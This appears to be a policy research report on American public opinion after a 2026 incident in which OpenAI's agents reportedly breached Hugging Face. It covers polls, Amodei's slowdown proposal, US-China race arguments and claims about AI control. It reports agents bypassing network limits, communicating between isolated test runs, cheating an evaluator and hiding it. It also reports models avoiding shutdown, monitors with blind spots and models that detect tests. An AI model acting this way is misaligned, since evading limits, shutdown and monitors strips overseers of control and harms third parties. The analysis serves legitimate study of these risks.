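Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the incident, so few polls can show whether opinion changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated some of its March questions in late September, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from September with answers from 2023.

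| Question | Before the incident | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| I would oppose an AI data centre in my community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The share expecting more harm than good from AI was 2 points lower after the incident than before it. That drop could be due to chance, because the two polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, which means a change between them has to exceed about 4.8 points to be statistically significant. Most of the change came earlier, when the share rose 11 points in the year to March.

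This is only weak evidence that the incident left people unmoved. The question is about day-to-day life, and someone could be horrified by what happened to Hugging Face and still find a chatbot useful for recipes. The incident might have no effect on answers to this question but a large effect on answers to one about catastrophe.

Opposition to data centres rose by 7 points, more than chance would easily produce. But Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) attributes the backlash to electricity prices. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had already measured a sharp rise in opposition between early spring and summer. Its survey ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident can't have caused that earlier rise.

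YouGov's question is much closer to the subject, and the change among liberals is large. But the two polls were more than three years apart, so the rise could have come at any point between them. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found almost the same level of concern among all Americans as in 2023 (45% against 46%). If about a quarter of adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national figure. So either much of the rise came after the spring, or other groups had become less concerned by then. This is weak evidence, because the spring poll had only about 1,100 respondents and could have missed some of a 5-point rise.

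The Pew Research Center (2026) has the best record of public concern about AI before the incident. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three summers. The last survey ended on 28 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A clear rise in Pew's next survey would therefore be hard to attribute to an existing trend.

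Polls on other questions suggest that opinion did not change immediately. On 25–27 July, within a week of the disclosure, YouGov (2026) found 63% saying that AI was advancing too quickly, the same share as in a Pew survey that February. A similar YouGov poll in early October found 71%, but it surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

The British evidence is also from September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports the rise in worry in the context of a series of warnings that week. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This measures whether people find the idea believable, while the American question measures concern, so the two series could move differently even if both publics reacted the same way.

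### How worried Americans were in September

Several pollsters asked about catastrophe for the first time in September, so their figures show how widespread concern was but not how much of it was new.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In a poll that ended on 18 September, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

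Quinnipiac's poll of 24–27 September found 73% concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). YouGov had found 45% in the spring, but most of the gap between the two pollsters must come from how they asked rather than from the incident, because even among liberals only 61% were concerned in YouGov's own September poll. Concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a weaker position than concern about AI ending humanity, and one poll was by phone and the other online.

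Such answers are also a limited guide to voters' priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken about seven weeks before the disclosure. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. About 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore listed AI, hardly more than the share among everyone else. An incident that persuaded more people to expect a catastrophe might do little to change how they vote.

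Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% must have supported the standards without that concern. That is about half of the 27% who were unconcerned or gave no opinion, so fear of catastrophe can't be the only reason people want standards.

Support for regulation was already high before the incident. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. That left little room for the incident to add supporters. It might still have made existing supporters care more, but these questions don't measure that.

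In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the people running AI companies and 29% had not much, a total of 74%. The interviews ended two days before President Trump announced that the companies would police themselves, so respondents were not reacting to that agreement.

People can distrust AI executives and still believe their warnings, because an executive who admits that his own product is dangerous seems to be arguing against his interests. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of or some trust in those leaders. If both samples represent the country, something like a quarter of Americans believe the warnings without trusting the people who give them.

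### The focus groups

The most direct evidence that the incident can persuade people comes from focus groups on AI risk that Engagious ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

In the first round, participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included risk tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, export controls on AI chips, and more say for citizens over data centres. People can support the last two for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI.

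Engagious's first script did much less than its second to make catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which gave an example of dangers that had seemed far-fetched in July. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both liberals and conservatives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

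This is consistent with the finding that messages about everyday harms work better, since the incident made a future danger somewhat like a present one.

But Engagious changed other things between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The incident was therefore only one of several improvements. The groups were small, nobody assigned participants to scripts at random, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. A much better test would be a survey experiment that told a random half of a large sample about the incident and the other half about the executives' warnings.

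Participants' views on regulation varied with their politics. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". These doubts concern whether AI can be governed, which the story of the incident did not address.

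Most participants had not heard of the incident, which may also explain why the national polls moved so little. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the story makes 15 in every 100 people who hear it newly concerned about catastrophe, and that a third of the country hears it. National concern would then rise by 5 points, which two polls the size of Quinnipiac's would only just detect. A story that is very persuasive in a focus group could therefore have little visible effect on a national poll.

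### Other explanations for the change

Even where concern did rise, the incident is only one of several possible explanations. The strongest alternative is the debate about slowing AI down, which was at its height when pollsters ran most of these surveys. By mid-September Musk, Altman and Amodei had all called for slower development, and President Trump had dismissed fears about AI.

The YouGov figures fit the effect of the executives' warnings better than the effect of the incident. In the first Engagious round, warnings from executives persuaded liberals but not conservatives. In the second, the incident persuaded both. If the incident had shifted national opinion, conservatives should have become more concerned too, and they didn't. This assumes that liberals and conservatives were equally likely to hear about the incident.

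The incident also helped cause the debate. Claims Journal reports that fears over security breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, led Amodei to promise to slow development. The incident may have changed opinion mainly by changing what prominent people said. The public also learned what had happened gradually. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's models had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

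The midterm elections are a weaker explanation. Candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI, which could have made voters of every kind more worried. But they talked a great deal about data centres and jobs, which should have affected answers to the Quinnipiac question on harm in daily life, and those answers hardly changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that few voters thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

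Party loyalty could explain why liberals and conservatives moved apart, but the gap existed before July. In October 2025, the research website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about it. The two studies measured concern differently, so the gap may have opened that winter or may have been easier to see in Quinnipiac's question. After the incident, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points, about the same as the 21 points in March.

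Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are than in whether they are worried at all. Including people who were somewhat concerned narrows the March gap to 11 points (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans). Politico's poll found a similar gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

The change of president since 2023 may have hidden a rise in concern among conservatives, because people may worry more about a technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. If the change raised concern among liberals and lowered it among conservatives by the same amount, YouGov's figures would imply a general rise of 9 points and a partisan shift of 10 points in each direction. Together these would give a rise of 19 points among liberals and a fall of 1 point among conservatives. The equal shifts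 are a guess, but the nearly flat figure among conservatives doesn't prove that the events of those three years had no effect on them.

Growing use of AI might matter too. In 2023, YouGov found that 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Use has spread quickly since then. Seeing what AI can do may make people more worried, or people who follow the subject closely may be more likely both to use AI and to have heard the warnings.

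A poll that was interviewing people on 21 July could separate the effect of the incident from most of these rival explanations. Researchers could compare people who answered just before OpenAI's disclosure with people who answered just after it. The calls for a slowdown were still weeks away then, and the election was equally close for both groups. Researchers would have to ask whether people had heard the news and check that the two groups were otherwise alike, because people who answer a survey late often differ from those who answer at once.

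## The 2026 call for a slowdown and the argument that China will not stop

In September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the head of a rival company asked the AI industry to slow down. President Trump answered that a slowdown would help China. Their dispute is largely about whether AI can be governed. A voter may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still see no point in an American law if she expects Chinese companies to carry on regardless.

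### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The Hugging Face incident also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

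Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need some help from governments because competition law restricts such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that the other side's compliance could be verified.

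Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He is therefore fairly optimistic about technical control, if governments and companies can make time for it.

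By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was also in favour. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted both US regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing.

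Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins and calling the people who asked for a slowdown a negative force, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media described the plan as an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not proposed a halt, so the European governments were rejecting something more drastic than his plan.

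On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord fits the views of people who trust companies to control their own systems and doubt that slowing them down would help.

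*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first. So he accepts much of the argument about China but disagrees with Trump about its implications.

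### Accepting the danger and doubting the law

Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings about AI as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, rather than accepting the danger and arguing that a law would be useless. But somebody who takes the warnings seriously can make the same argument about China, and some policymakers have come close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a view that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT appeared, that AI with general abilities like a person's would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Because they expected AI to be so powerful, supporters of this view concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first.

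American politicians often use the AI race with China to argue against rules at home, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 Senate hearing, he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not burden developers with "European-style regulations".

The argument that China will not stop can reduce support for a US law without reducing fear of AI. For example, a hypothetical voter puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, with 12 points coming from AI built in America and 8 from AI built in China. She thinks a US law would halve the American part, removing 6 points. Then a speech convinces her that, under such a law, Chinese companies would race ahead and take more risks, adding 4 points to their part. She now expects the law to reduce the total risk by only 2 points, so she has a third as much reason to support it,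 even though she is as frightened as before about what happens without it.

She may still support a treaty. An agreement that halved the danger in both countries would reduce it by 10 points. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that both governments would sign and obey it, pursuing it would reduce the danger by an average of 2.5 points, a little more than the American law would. If she comes to think the chance is even, the average reduction would be 5 points. Unlike the fatalists in the climate surveys, she has given up only on one country acting alone. A voter who also dreads Chinese dominance in itself might think the American law would do more harm than good and still want the treaty.

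How much an American law could achieve also depends on which danger people have in mind. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and American rules on testing might have prevented that regardless of what Chinese laboratories did. China matters much more if the danger is a superintelligence that could escape from whoever built it. In that case, slowing American companies would only postpone the danger until somebody else caught up, although Amodei would say the delay is valuable because researchers would use the time.

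Amodei answered the race argument by asking Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chip controls may reassure American voters who fear falling behind, but they also give China a reason to refuse the agreement that the plan eventually needs. Other critics thought the plan was too generous to Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

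### An experiment on the arms race in 2018

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 2,000 Americans placed AI near the bottom of fifteen global risks. The researchers also tested arguments about a race with China on the same people. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and the race it described was over military AI.

Everyone first read that leading analysts saw the beginning of an "AI arms race", with the two countries investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. One group of 510 people read nothing more. *Appendix B* gives the texts that the other three groups read:

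- The nationalist text (505 people) argued that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China and work with technology companies on military AI. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The text on the risks of war (493 people) warned that both countries might rush to use military AI that they "do not fully understand or can control", with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk predicting that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
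- The text on common humanity (492 people) opened with the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who called AI potentially the worst event in the history of civilisation and added that, with proper management, researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

People then judged two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some advantages. These are the weighted results:

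| Text | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the introduction | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| Risks of war | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the text on the risks of war had a statistically significant effect, and only on views about military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that agreement fell by 27%. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, so the 27% is probably a relative change in the average answer. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or roughly 30%, excluding people who answered "don't know".

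Even this effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published answers gives a p-value of about 0.016, but Zhang and Dafoe tested three texts on two statements, and a strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.008. Support for investment fell among people who read a warning about uncontrollable military AI followed by Musk's prediction of war, but not among those who read the same warning in the Hawking text, which went on to say that proper management could make AI a force for good. If the effect is real, this difference fits the prediction that reassurance about control weakens the demand for caution, though one pair of texts is very weak evidence.

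The nationalist text did not increase support for military investment. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read that a race with China was under way, so this result doesn't show that the race argument is weak. The experiment tested the effect of an extra argument on people who already had the race in mind, which is different from the effect of bringing up China in a conversation about safety laws, as politicians did in 2026.

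Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. The correlation between answers to the two statements was only −0.05 in *Appendix C*, and a little stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read about the risks of war. GovAI suggests that campaigners who want less competition would have to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely, because people do not assume this.

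Americans also did not think their country was clearly ahead. Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate AI research in the US and the other half to rate it in China. About 46% called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% said the same of Chinese research.

### A conflict scenario and 42 readers

In a small online experiment from 2025, a researcher recruited 42 people from a chat channel whose members knew a good deal about AI. The researcher asked about half of them to imagine being the US president in a scenario where China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and China plans to give it control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. About eight of the participants given this scenario (38%) said they would authorise the strike.

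Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next hundred years.

| Event | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
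| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

A frightening story about a Chinese breakthrough raised people's estimates of how likely cooperation was by 5 to 9 points. They may have reasoned that a near-disaster would push both governments to negotiate, much as an accident can lead to stricter rules.

However, the evidence is very thin. The combined p-value for the four questions was 0.040, just below the usual threshold, with about 21 people in each group. The four increases are not independent, because one optimistic person could raise all four averages. The participants were also unusually interested in AI, and they were asked how likely agreements were over a century, not whether they would support one now.

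Neither experiment tested the argument that Trump and his allies made. A suitable experiment would show everyone the same proposal for a US law, tell a random half that China would not slow down, and then ask separately about the danger of AI, the law and a treaty. If that half supported the law less but was equally afraid, something other than fear would have to explain the difference, such as doubt that AI can be governed.

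### Wanting to lead and wanting shared oversight

Surveys suggest that many Americans care about the AI race with China but do not see it as a reason to forgo oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On ten-point scales, 72% rated the importance of the US being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher. But 78% gave the same rating to the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems for safety, so at least half of respondents must have rated both American leadership and safety monitoring at 6 or higher.

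The researchers also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the other options, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or one between government and business, and fewer picked the US government or private firms alone.

Fear of China had some influence on this choice. People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to favour the US government or private firms, but this concern made no significant difference to how often they chose a multinational partnership. Based on the published coefficients, somebody who rated their concern at 10 had about 2.5 times the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership as somebody who rated it at 5, other things being equal. People who thought monitoring was very important tended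 to favour a multinational partnership.

This is only indirect evidence about treaties. A "multinational partnership" could mean the US and its allies without China, and running an AI system together is different from agreeing to limit one. The 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute has a similar weakness. International scientific organisations were among the top choices to decide how advanced AI develops, but choosing them is not the same as supporting an agreement between governments to restrain themselves.

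*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A slowdown agreement would need the US and China above all, so the average preference across the seven countries is less encouraging than it looks. But support for regulating AI at all was high in both the US and China. Preferences for international rules were strongest for AI in warfare, where people may see most easily that one country's restraint is not enough. The proposals did not mention whether a rival would sign up, which might matter more to Americans than whether the rules were national or international.

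Beating China is not most Americans' main goal for AI policy either. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said competing with China was very important, far fewer than said the same about human control. The RAND figure of 72% is higher partly because it counts ratings as low as 6 out of 10, a lower bar than "very important". The third of people who told the Napolitan News Service that they feared losing the lead to China more than lax regulation are the most likely to accept Trump's argument. Some of them might still back an agreement that bound both countries, since they object only to limits on one side, but the question did not offer that choice.

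In the CBS News poll, Democrats were much keener on a slowdown than Republicans. The interviews took place only days after Trump's remarks, so some Republicans may have been following him. The poll cannot show this, because CBS News did not ask the same question before 12 September. The parties agree more on who should control AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted that month for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law. Half thought that AI was moving too fast, and voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. But AI came last among the 13 issues listed, so a politician who ignored those views might lose few votes.

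### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met later in September. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their talks on AI to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (2026) reported that experts thought a slowdown agreement unlikely because both leaders seemed uninterested or even hostile. The meeting instead led the White House to take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay.

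The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump claimed they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included it.

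A hotline might persuade a sceptical voter that China is willing to talk, but it does not slow AI development. Someone who thinks China would cheat on a slowdown needs to hear how inspectors would catch it, and neither the hotline nor the Shenzhen statements address this. The talks may therefore have strengthened the belief that the two countries can share information more than the belief that they can restrain each other.

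The September and October polls discussed so far cannot settle this. Some of the interviews took place around the time of the first meeting, but the questions were about the pace of AI and the government's goals, not whether the US and China could reach an agreement. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey provides a baseline. Americans on average put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at between 40% and 48%, depending on the issue. The highest figure was for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, although only 28% of people thought cooperation on that had a better than 60% chance, and 32% gave it less than 40%. Pollsters could repeat the question word for word, but a change since 2018 would reflect eight years of rivalry as well as two meetings. To measure the effect of the talks themselves, they would need to ask it before and after the next round.

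## Whether the messages about control are accurate

Amodei, Trump and their critics all made claims about whether anyone can control AI. Such claims can persuade people whether or not they are true, so a message's effect on opinion doesn't show whether it is accurate.

A message can be tested on whether its claim about AI is true, whether it moves people towards the best-supported estimates of the danger, and whether it conveys how uncertain those estimates are. It can pass the first test and fail the others. For example, Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. A headline quoting him would be true, but readers who adopted his figure would have a far higher estimate than most AI researchers and be far too certain of it.

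### "AI is only a tool"

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson's *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) makes the best recent case for this claim. They argue that in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's system did exactly what its makers built it to do. If developers give AI agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforce the rules, a harmful shortcut becomes the logical way to reach the goal. In their view, the notes that agents write as they work are just plausible text, so nobody should read intentions into them. They want the law to hold the company liable.

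They were criticising the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes agents that bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents did this without a human directing the individual steps, which an ordinary tool does not do.

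The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite she neither ordered nor expected, and a company can be responsible for its agents in the same way. The evidence supports saying that AI systems are products, that companies are responsible for what their systems do, and that the most capable systems can take harmful steps nobody chose. This message doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI has a mind. The panel uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour.

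### "A kill switch would keep us safe"

In August 2026, a congressman's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*. Trump has reassured people that there will always be something to stop a rogue AI: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

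An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, the system does not resist, and the shutdown reaches every copy.

The evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown is fairly reassuring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the most thorough test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

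Thorstad points out that the models were not causing any harm, so the test is weak evidence of whether an AI would resist while causing a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, it can't show that an AI would comply.

The evidence on noticing the problem is worse. Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of them every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. If it had had an even chance of catching any attack on any run, the chance of missing a given attack all ten times would have been about 1 in 1,000, and it would probably have caught all 40 at least once. It must therefore have blind spots, which repeated checks don't remove. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but a company can easily design an alarm for an incident it has already studied.

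Reaching every copy of a rogue AI may be hardest of all. Vermeer, at RAND, explored ways to counter one that had already spread around the world. The options included a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the entire internet, either of which would do enormous damage.

Evidence supports the claim that operators can generally stop today's AI systems once they notice a problem, and that better monitoring would help them notice sooner. Nobody has shown that operators could stop a very capable system that evades detection.

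### "AI is already out of control"

Whether this is true depends heavily on how loss of control is defined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) counts any case where people can't dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI that acts on its own. OpenAI plainly failed to limit what its agents did in July, so the incident arguably qualifies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses a narrower definition, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident doesn't meet that definition, because people stopped it.

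In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". That was five months before the incident, and AI has advanced quickly since. They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, polled its panel a few months later, the figure on a similar measure was 1.5 hours.

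Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-copying. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole ability, and would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and it means that there are signs of danger but the tests behind them are weak. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

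Three of the paper's six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so their caution is surprising. But the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, a year before the incident.

The panel's position lies between the alarming and the comforting versions. It finds that stopping the July activity does not guarantee that people can keep more capable agents under control. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel's earlier report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An accurate message would be that a leading company temporarily lost control of some of its agents and then regained it, and that nobody can promise the same outcome with much more capable ones.

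### "Development cannot be stopped"

Amodei thinks a complete halt is infeasible, and he has some reason to, since governments rejected his milder plan. Competition also makes safeguards expensive for any one company.

The best evidence against the claim is that the US government has already limited access to AI models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. These measures delayed the release of finished models but did not stop either company from training the next one.

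A worldwide halt would need tools that governments do not have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours a halt, calls for an international "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. Governments would have to build it together. One 2024 proposal is a chip that runs only with a valid licence, but Axios reports that existing versions would need to be made harder to bypass, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

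Unlike the claims about tools and kill switches, the claim that nobody can stop AI depends partly on the people who hear it. Whether governments restrain AI companies depends on whether voters and officials press for it, and fewer will do so if they think it is hopeless. Widespread belief in the claim could therefore help make it true. On the evidence, no government can halt AI development worldwide today, but governments can delay particular models. A wider halt would require an agreement and a way to check that everyone was complying.

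### "Regulation would make it safe"

The strongest support for this claim comes from other industries. The UN panel notes that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also finds that before the July incident, OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which a law can require.

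There is also room for improvement. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required. In an outside test, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

However, regulators need reliable tests to decide whether a model is safe. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible, since no responsible researcher would release an AI onto the internet to see whether it could survive there. If so, better funding for evaluators would only partly solve the problem.

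The laws are also new or incomplete. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control among four risks that developers of general AI must assess, but under the EU's timetable the European Commission could start fining them only in August 2026. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House that same month announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it. This makes the framework hard for outsiders to judge. The incident laws in California and New York did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

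Regulation could make AI safer, mainly by preventing careless failures and revealing problems earlier, but no regulator can yet certify that a highly capable system will stay under control.

### Estimates of catastrophe

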